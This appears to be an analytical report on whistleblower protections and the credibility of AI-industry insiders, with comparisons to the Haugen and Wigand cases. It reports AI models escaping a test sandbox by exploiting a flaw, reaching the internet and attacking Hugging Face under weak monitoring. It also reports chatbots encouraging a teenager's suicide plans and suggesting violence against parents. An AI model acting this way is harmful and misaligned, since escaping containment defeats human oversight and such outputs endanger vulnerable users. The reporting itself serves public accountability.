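The directive covers many more people than SB 53. Contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff qualify if they learned of the breach through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that California did not do the same, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI and a company could pressure one through the other.

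A person may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The recipient must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the person suffers harm at work and claims retaliation, a court must presume that the report caused it unless the employer proves otherwise. The person cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement.

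The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the main authority for companies that make general-purpose models. It opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit evidence in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through the same encrypted system. For the tool's first eight months, though, the directive protected people who reported on the AI Act only if their reports also concerned another EU law that the directive already covered.

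EU law also protects some disclosures to the press. OpenAI's European appendix lists the conditions, such as an authority's failure to act in time or an imminent danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA has an equivalent protection.

The directive's main weakness for AI is that it protects only reports about breaches of law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so poor monitoring of an unreleased model may not be a breach. The directive does cover reports of breaches that are very likely to happen, such as the imminent release in Europe of a highly capable model whose risks the company has not assessed as the act requires. An employee in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but would struggle to enforce a European country's employment protections against an employer in California.

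### Four conversations

The table shows how these laws apply to the researcher who thinks her company monitors its new model poorly. The European column applies only if she works in an EU country.

| She tells | US law in 2025 | SB 53 | AIWPA, if enacted | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No protection | Protected if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Protected if the company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Protected only if a breach of the AI Act is likely |
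| A regulator | No protection | The same, if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | The same | The same, including reports to the AI Office |
| An outside evaluator | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection, unless the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports |
| A journalist | No protection | No protection | No protection | Protected only if a breach is likely and the conditions for going public are met |

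Under SB 53, her job in monitoring probably makes her a covered employee, but her protection depends more on what she tells her manager. "Our logs are too thin" is a judgement about the company's work, and on its own it doesn't describe a catastrophic risk. She would do better to explain that the model can find and exploit software flaws, that the logs would not show it escaping, and that a model loose on hospital networks could kill more than 50 people. The claim about deaths is a forecast, which is the kind of claim insiders are least able to support. She would have to defend it to be protected for reporting on the company's work, which is what insiders know best. The AIWPA would also require a specific danger, but not an estimate of deaths.

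SB 53 protects an employee who warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law. She would lose that protection if she wrote to the Office of Emergency Services instead, because the law does not list that office as a recipient for such warnings. She might reasonably choose it, since it receives companies' incident reports.

Her protection ends when she talks to the evaluator, even though a specialist in testing models may be far better able to assess her concern than a state lawyer. The company could permit the conversation, and the EU directive explicitly allows an employer to appoint an outside body to receive reports. Such a body would resemble the independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. Without permission, the company can treat the conversation as a breach of confidence. Evaluators themselves have little protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 does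 not protect them if a company punishes them for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation.

SB 53 does not protect an employee's interview with a journalist, even if she thinks disaster is imminent. It still protects her earlier reports to her manager and the attorney general. If the company fires her the day after the article appears, she can argue that those reports contributed to its decision. The company will respond that it would have fired anyone who gave confidential information to a newspaper, and a court may well agree.

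She would be much better protected if the company had promised in its published framework to record everything the model did. Its failure to do so would then violate SB 53, and she could report the violation without being a covered employee or predicting a catastrophe. She could also report it to any government agency. The law would still not protect her if she told the evaluator or the journalist. Companies can avoid such violations by promising less, so the law may encourage them to write vaguer frameworks.

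### Paying whistleblowers

SB 53 and the AIWPA are meant to restore what a whistleblower lost, but neither offers a reward. Julie Menin's proposal in New York City would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, though The Business Times mentions no percentage.

The SEC already runs a programme of this kind, which pays between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. The False Claims Act also lets a private person sue a company that defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money. According to Justice Department statistics cited by Luskin, whistleblowers accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money the government recovered from 1987 to 2023. An AI employee could use the Act if her company lied to a federal customer about what its system does.

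A whistleblower's reward is a share of the fine, and a company can be fined only for breaking a rule. The researcher in the example would get nothing, because her company broke no law. Luskin notes that Congress usually offers rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The sums may also be too small to change anyone's mind. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so even a 30% share would come to $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was risking equity worth about $1.7 million.

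A reward also makes it easy for the company to accuse the witness of speaking for money. That accusation should carry less weight here than with other witnesses, because under Menin's proposal the authorities pay only after recovering a fine, which requires evidence beyond the whistleblower's word.

### Too narrow, or too risky for secrets?

Critics of SB 53 mostly object to the people and risks it leaves out. LawAI observes that, read literally, the law does not protect a warning about a risk of 49 deaths because the toll is too small, whereas New York's law can cover significant harm to one person. SB 53 also protects only employees, even though developers use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors in a series of amendments that also cut the largest civil penalty from $10 million to $1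 million.

The arguments for a narrower law don't justify excluding contractors who do the same safety work as employees, since those contractors are just as well informed. One argument, which LawAI accepts, is that people responsible for catastrophic risks are likely to make better-informed reports than other staff. Another is that a narrower law may be easier to pass. California passed SB 53, with Anthropic's support, a year after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill.

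Luskin mainly criticizes the AIWPA for not expressly protecting someone who reports that a company ignored its own safety procedures, as employees said OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4o in 2024. The danger clause would cover the worst of these cases, but not a report of a skipped test when nobody can yet describe the danger because only the test could have revealed it. SB 53 handles this better, because a large frontier developer breaks the law if it departs from its published framework.

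AI companies make the opposite objection, that these laws put trade secrets at risk. A worried employee may hand over more than an official needs, and LawAI points out that California does not require officials to keep reports to the attorney general confidential. But SB 53 and the AIWPA protect disclosures only to officials and people inside the company, not to competitors or the public.

Trade secrets law also leaves employees exposed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover warnings about lawful dangers. The AIWPA would protect a "lawful act" of disclosure but does not mention trade secrets, so a company could argue that handing over confidential test results was unlawful. Congress could extend the 2016 immunity to warnings about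 serious dangers and require agencies to keep the material confidential. Employees would then know what they could hand over, and companies would have less reason to fear a leak.

Public disclosure is harder to reconcile with secrecy. AIWI wants the AIWPA to protect it where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. A company cannot recover a secret once a newspaper has printed it, and the employee may have misjudged the danger. But an official may have no power to act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law. If the company also ignores the warning, an employee under SB 53 has no protected way left to warn the people at risk.

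## Comparison cases: bereaved parents, Frances Haugen and Jeffrey Wigand

An AI employee whose warnings go unanswered can still go public without legal protection, as the tobacco scientist Jeffrey Wigand did in 1995. Wigand's case, Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and the testimony of parents whose children used AI chatbots suggest that insiders and victims supply different evidence, although campaigners often present AI insiders as the industry's equivalent of victims. The campaigns against tobacco and social media needed both kinds of evidence.

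### Three parents before the Senate

On 16 September 2025 three parents testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after confiding in ChatGPT. The third parent, a Texas mother, testified as Jane Doe. Her son survived and was then living in a residential treatment centre.

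Much of Raine's and Doe's evidence is chatbot-generated text that they later found on their sons' phones, and anyone with the full logs can check their claims about it. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) reported that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. He said the chatbot had discouraged Adam from letting his family notice his plans and had offered to write a suicide note. Doe said that Character.AI's chatbots had sexually exploited her son and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

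The chatbots' causal role is harder to establish. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT "ultimately took his life". The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether Adam would have lived without it. Raine also said that OpenAI knew who its suicidal users were, and cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Altman had calculated that number in an interview from the worldwide suicide rate and the share of the population that uses ChatGPT. He did not take it from OpenAI's records, so it cannot show that the company could identify those people.

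Raine had no way of seeing OpenAI's safety tests, so he also relied on insiders. He said that the company had compressed months of testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. OpenAI employees had made that accusation through the Washington Post in 2024, when they could not point to anyone the model had hurt. Raine could add an account of Adam's death. The link between the hurried testing and the death remains unproven, because the tests concerned catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

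The companies also held evidence that the families wanted. In the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia says that Character.AI's owner claimed her son's last messages as trade secrets, and that her lawyers had read them but she had not been allowed to. Doe said the company had forced her into private arbitration under a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. OpenAI used secrecy and arbitration against its own staff in much the same way in its 2024 exit papers. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) wrote that no company should be able to conceal evidence of harm to children behind "fine print".

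### How the companies replied

Hawley had invited the companies, but none sent a witness. In NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, OpenAI said that it was working on a way to estimate users' ages and would introduce parental controls by the end of the month. But in court, it argued that Adam's own "misuse" or "improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

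In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It settled several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, in January 2026, so the court in her case will not decide whether its chatbots caused her son's death.

Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded records about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), refers to "several parents" who had lost children to suicide, although only two of the three had. The error is small, but an opponent could use it to cast doubt on a witness who never made the claim.

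### California's SB 243

Garcia's work in Sacramento contributed more to SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, than the hearing in Washington did. The law defines these as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Garcia had appeared at a press conference with the bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, and testified for it at several hearings. Both chambers passed the bill before the parents spoke to Congress. The Assembly voted 59 to 1 on 10 September and the Senate 33 to 3 the next day, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office.

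Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. "First in the nation" is generous, since New York had adopted narrower rules for AI companions that spring. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that offers companion chatbots must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human;
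- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
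- report each year, from July 2027, how often it referred users to crisis services.

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Garcia welcomed the law as a guarantee that a companion chatbot could no longer speak to a child about suicide. The law doesn't guarantee this, because a company can have a protocol that sometimes fails. It also doesn't require the safety testing and independent certification that Doe asked Congress to make mandatory before companies release AI products. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

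Other states copied SB 243, often with wider exemptions. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) follows Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI. Her loss gave her access to legislators but little influence over the wording of Colorado's chatbot bill. One of its sponsors told her she could comment on it, but she says his office then went silent for weeks. A person with knowledge of the drafting told NPR that Google had worked on the bill. The final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, and critics think these exemptions might cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

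Some analysts think legislators are moving too fast. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and warns against "moral panic". She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents. Doe's testimony partly counters the case for parental tools, because she had used parental controls and limited her son's screen time. Still, three families are too few to show how often chatbots do harm or which safeguard would prevent most of it.

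Congress had passed no chatbot law by September 2026. In October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resembled those that states had just settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a dispute Frances Haugen had helped start.

### Haugen brings documents

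Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed internal documents on her computer screen. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies before Senate Commerce Committee* (Baker, 2021) reports that she released tens of thousands of pages.

Haugen prepared carefully before giving her name. Lawyers from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed complaints for her with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors about what its research showed. No federal law specifically protected an employee who warned that a social network harmed teenagers, but securities law covered her complaints, as it did those of OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers three years later. She also gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, though the SEC's rules did not clearly protect her for doing so. The Journal began publishing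 them on 13 September 2021, and she revealed her identity on television on 3 October.

Two days later Haugen testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee with two lawyers present. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives and had not worked on the subjects of her testimony. This would have been a serious objection if she had offered only her word, but it did little to discredit her because she was mostly presenting research by colleagues who had worked on those subjects.

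Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had told the same senators the week before that the research was "not a bombshell". Senator Marsha Blackburn recalls in *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of Haugen's hearing, that she reminded Davis that Facebook had done the research itself. Blackburn cited its finding that 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison. Teenagers' own reports cannot establish how much of their distress Instagram caused, but they gave Facebook evidence of a problem, and that evidence was central to Haugen's charge that the company had misled the public.

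Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, wrote that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". She mainly asked that independent researchers get full access to Facebook's data. She also wanted Congress to let people sue over how platforms' algorithms promote content, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing*. That would have meant changing Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most suits over what users post.

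### What Haugen's disclosures led to

Congress did neither. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Two years later, a Senate committee advanced four new proposals, some covering chatbots. By then, the House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

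European legislators went further. Haugen had already testified to British and European parliamentary committees when she repeated her charges to a House subcommittee in December 2021 (Haugen, 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*). The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and gives approved researchers a right to request data, which is close to what Haugen wanted. The UK's Online Safety Act followed in October 2023 and requires platforms to protect children from harmful content, though it gave researchers no such right. Haugen helped advocates of both laws but did not start either, since the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of its own in May 2021.

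In the United States, the result came through the courts. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, citing the recent reports about Facebook's research, and many states sued Meta in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026, in the second week of a trial. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit minors to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and accept an independent auditor. Meta denied the allegations.

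Haugen shares the credit for this settlement with other insiders, who gave much of the key testimony. One of them, Arturo Béjar, told the court that Meta's own studies found young users were exposed to harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom told NPR that the states would have struggled to get some of these changes through legislation. She also thought the money was "hardly a body blow" to a company that had earned around $16 billion in the previous quarter.

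A leak can also make later leaks harder, because if managers learn from it that research is a liability, they may commission less of it and leave later insiders with fewer documents to disclose. At the parents' hearing, Hawley said two Meta whistleblowers had told the subcommittee a week earlier that the company suppressed studies showing harm to children.

### Wigand and the cigarette papers

Haugen and Senator Richard Blumenthal both compared Facebook with the tobacco industry. Blumenthal had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, and he recalled when their files showed that they had known the dangers of smoking and hidden the research.

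Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette maker, in 1989. The company dismissed him in March 1993. *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Marie Brenner's 1996 profile in Vanity Fair, describes how the company then kept him quiet by making his severance pay and health insurance depend on a confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson accused him of breaking the agreement by discussing his severance with a former colleague, sued him and suspended his benefits. One of his daughters had a serious chronic illness, and he signed a stricter agreement, with no end date, to get the benefits back. OpenAI used vested equity for a similar purpose, but medical care is harder for a family to do without than shares.

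Wigand nevertheless secretly advised the Food and Drug Administration, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS had not signed his agreement with Brown & Williamson, but its lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break it, so that November CBS broadcast a report without the interview.

On 29 November 1995, Wigand testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, although a Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose company secrets. He said that Brown & Williamson used ammonia compounds to increase the effect of nicotine, that its lawyers had altered the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that its former chief executive had lied to Congress when he denied believing that nicotine was addictive. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its interview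 with him the next month.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand again and hired investigators, who compiled a 500-page dossier accusing him of offences from shoplifting to domestic violence. The company's representatives gave the material to journalists. The Wall Street Journal checked the main claims and reported that many had little or contradictory evidence and some were plainly false. By then Wigand, who had earned about $300,000 a year as an executive, was teaching at a high school for about $30,000, and his marriage had broken down.

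The dossier did less damage than it might have, because the case against the industry did not depend on Wigand's character. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. They included a 1963 memo in which its top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The New York Times began reporting on the documents in May 1994. An anonymous sender also mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to get the set back and lost, and the university put it online in July 1995.

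Wigand could explain what such documents meant and describe the company's practices when he worked there, decades after the memo. In 2006, after a trial with far more evidence, a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted and had lied about it.

On 23 November 1998 the four largest manufacturers, including Brown & Williamson, reached a settlement with 46 states. The manufacturers agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and publish internal documents. Four other states, including Mississippi, had settled separately. The states were seeking the cost of treating sick smokers, so they could point to actual patients and bills. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

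### The cases side by side

| Case | Harm suffered or predicted | Documents or word alone | Legal protection | Time to a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 2024–2025 | Suffered by their own children | Chat logs, though companies withheld some | Free to speak and sue, but one company invoked arbitration and trade secrecy | About a year from Garcia's lawsuit to the signing of SB 243 |
| Haugen, 2021 | Suffered by other people | Tens of thousands of pages | SEC rules covered her complaints, but not clearly her leak to the press | Two years to the UK act and almost five to Meta's US settlement |
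| Wigand, 1995 | Suffered by other people | His word, supported by papers that someone else had leaked | Very little | Three years to the settlement and over 13 to a federal law |
| AI insiders, since 2024 | Mostly predicted | Mostly word alone, with OpenAI's exit papers as the main exception | Little before 2026, then partial protection in California | About 16 months from the "Right to Warn" letter to the signing of SB 53 |

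The last column gives the order of events and does not measure what the testimony achieved. Mississippi had sued before Wigand testified, and the European laws were already in preparation when Haugen spoke. The times also depend on what counts as a binding rule, since a settlement binds only the companies that sign it.

Haugen and Wigand showed that their companies knew about the harm, but they did not take the place of the victims. Smokers had already fallen ill, and parents had told Blumenthal about children with eating disorders. The comparison therefore does not support treating AI insiders as the counterpart of victims. An AI insider who warns of a future catastrophe has to show what the company knew and also persuade people that the harm is coming.

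AI insiders who report something that has already happened are much closer to Haugen. The employees who complained about the rushed testing of GPT-4o could have been in her position if they had published the test records.

### The insiders nobody remembers

Haugen and Wigand are famous because they succeeded, and anyone who studied only Haugen would overestimate what a Facebook insider could expect to achieve. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found that politicians in countries including Honduras and Azerbaijan were using fake accounts to manipulate the public. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have barred her from criticising the company. The Guardian published her account in April 2021, six months before Haugen testified, but it drew much less attention in Washington.

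Research that starts from the wrongdoing avoids part of this problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, a larger share than the media or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

In 82% of cases with a named employee, the employee reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Money seems to have helped people accept that risk. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries.

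The study leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same economists, estimates how many there are by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books closely. The paper concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected.

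The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar share for employees in its 2024 study of 1,921 fraud cases worldwide. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and just over half of those tips came from employees, which means employee tips exposed about 22% of all cases. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer, so the company usually wanted to know. Companies are likely to be less receptive to an employee who reports that the company itself is doing something dangerous.

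These figures cannot predict how often AI employees will expose a danger. Fraud is illegal, and auditors and regulators have a right to inspect a company's accounts, but few outsiders have comparable access to an unreleased AI model. Employees may therefore reveal a larger share of the problems that become public at AI companies than they do in fraud cases, but more problems may also stay hidden.

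## How credible the accounts have proved

The records that have emerged mostly confirm what AI insiders said they saw. Some of the most serious claims remain unresolved because the companies hold the records that could settle them, and it is too early to check the insiders' forecasts. The most important new evidence concerns the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

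### The warnings before the breach

Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures. They also said that when colleagues asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

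The reporters saw the emails, so the story does not depend only on the memories of two unnamed people. But the Times did not publish the emails in full, and readers cannot tell how specific they were. A complaint about too little monitoring combines an observation with a judgement, but it is not a prediction that the models would attack another company.

OpenAI's own report on the breach, published a month before the Times article, supports the observation. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that the models had no system that automatically reviewed and blocked risky activity. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see how far the models could go, and relied on the sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain them. By 26 May the models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal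 team noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks later. OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

In late October OpenAI gave the employees' accounts further support, probably unintentionally. Constantin reports that OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the breach. This suggests that the closer monitoring the employees wanted could have given OpenAI time to intervene. But the company already knew what the attack looked like, and a replay of one attack cannot show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

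Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the reply the Times printed, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

Congress had asked about monitoring before the emails became public. In August, the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar asked how the company had monitored the agent, and whether it tested models on a separate system "not monitored by default". OpenAI replied that its engineers were building systems to shut models down automatically, according to The Next Web (2026). At the time, alerts still went to staff, who paused the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The Office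 of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs. Casar and his colleagues later pointed out that the reply had also not mentioned the employees' warnings, which Congress learned about from a newspaper. OpenAI may have thought the question was about its systems rather than its staff.

The best argument for giving the two employees less credit is hindsight. A company of several thousand people receives many warnings, and after an accident reporters look for the one that came true. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails warned of problems that never occurred, which is a reason not to treat the two as proven forecasters. But their observation that the monitoring was thin was correct whether or not the models escaped.

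The AI critic Gary Marcus had no such reservations, and predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents. California sued seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri answered that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His reply does not address whether executives dismissed a warning from their own staff, though it may be a fair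 answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless.

### Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Former OpenAI staff also testified under oath in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the company and its investor Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most damaging evidence on safety. She testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Helen Toner told the Senate in 2024 that internal safeguards are fragile when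 money is at stake. Murati's account is a concrete example of this from someone more senior than most of the other insiders.

Murati had started a competing company by then, which gave her a reason to want OpenAI to look bad. But she also said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She would have had little reason to volunteer that if she only wanted to hurt Altman.

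Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, backed up Toner's claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo had said the same in 2024. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times, then confirmed it. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Campbell cited the episode as a sign that OpenAI did not uphold its safety processes. Microsoft's reversal is better evidence that the test took place than Campbell's testimony, since she may have learned of it from colleagues.

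Campbell also said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products during her years there. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that at the end of 2024 she was told the company would dissolve both her AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team. Superalignment had in fact ended that May, after its leaders left, so either Campbell or the reporter seems to have confused the two events. Both teams did close, but the error shows that even an account given under oath can reach the public with ordinary mistakes in it.

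Musk's lawyers chose much of this evidence to help his case. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit in May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Its verdict concerned Musk's claims against the company and does not establish whether Altman misled Murati about the safety review.

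### Suchir Balaji's charge of lawbreaking

Most AI insiders who have spoken publicly have described dangers that did not involve lawbreaking, but Suchir Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking the law. He had worked there for almost four years before leaving in August 2024. That October, he told the New York Times that he had helped gather the internet data used to train GPT-4 and had come to believe that using it this way violated copyright.

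OpenAI does not dispute that it trained its models on copyrighted material, but it denies that doing so broke the law. It had told a House of Lords committee in a submission that nobody could train today's leading models without such material. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji went through all four in an essay on his website and stressed the last. He argued that a chatbot trained on a website's answers can draw away the visitors who used to read them, and he pointed to falling traffic at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions.

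Balaji knew the data well from his job but had no special authority on copyright, and judges have since disagreed about how the law applies to AI training. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although its keeping of pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta the same week because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. That judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, for much the same reason Balaji gave. Neither ruling determines whether OpenAI's conduct was legal.

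Balaji died in November 2024, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. About a week before he died, lawyers for the Times had named him in a court filing as someone with relevant documents. Nobody can now question him, so checking his account will depend on whatever documents survive.

The Times published both Balaji's charge and the two employees' warnings. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of the article on the warnings, notes that the Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and that both deny the claims. The lawsuit gives the paper an obvious interest in Balaji's charge, but it has much less interest in how OpenAI monitors its tests, and OpenAI's own report supports that story.

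### The main claims and what has happened since

| Claim | Kind | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of staff who refused its exit terms. | Observation | The exit papers and Altman's admission | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board approved it. | Observation | Microsoft's confirmation | Confirmed |
| OpenAI monitored its newest models poorly during tests. | Observation and judgement | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach | Confirmed |
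| Confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with their employer. | Observation | OpenAI's 2024 release allowed reports to government agencies | Contradicted in part |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders). | Observation | Flaws in other OpenAI systems, but no access records | Open |
| AGI is plausible by September 2027 (Saunders). | Forecast | More autonomous systems, but the date has not arrived | Open |
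| OpenAI put products ahead of safety (Leike). | Judgement | Closed teams, sworn testimony and the executives' reply to the two employees | Open, with strong support |
| OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o. | Observation | OpenAI admits a stressful launch but denies cutting corners | Open |
| People who build AI believe it could kill everyone (Coxon). | Observation of others' beliefs | Named colleagues agree | Confirmed for some, open for most |
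| OpenAI broke copyright law (Balaji). | Legal judgement | Divided rulings in cases against other companies | Open |

William Saunders's security claim has become more believable but remains unconfirmed. Frenkel and colleagues report that in 2026 outside researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code. In July the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to find a flaw that could have given access to all of OpenAI's Slack. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the firm had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. But these flaws were found more than two years after Saunders left, and they do not show who could copy GPT-4 while he worked there.

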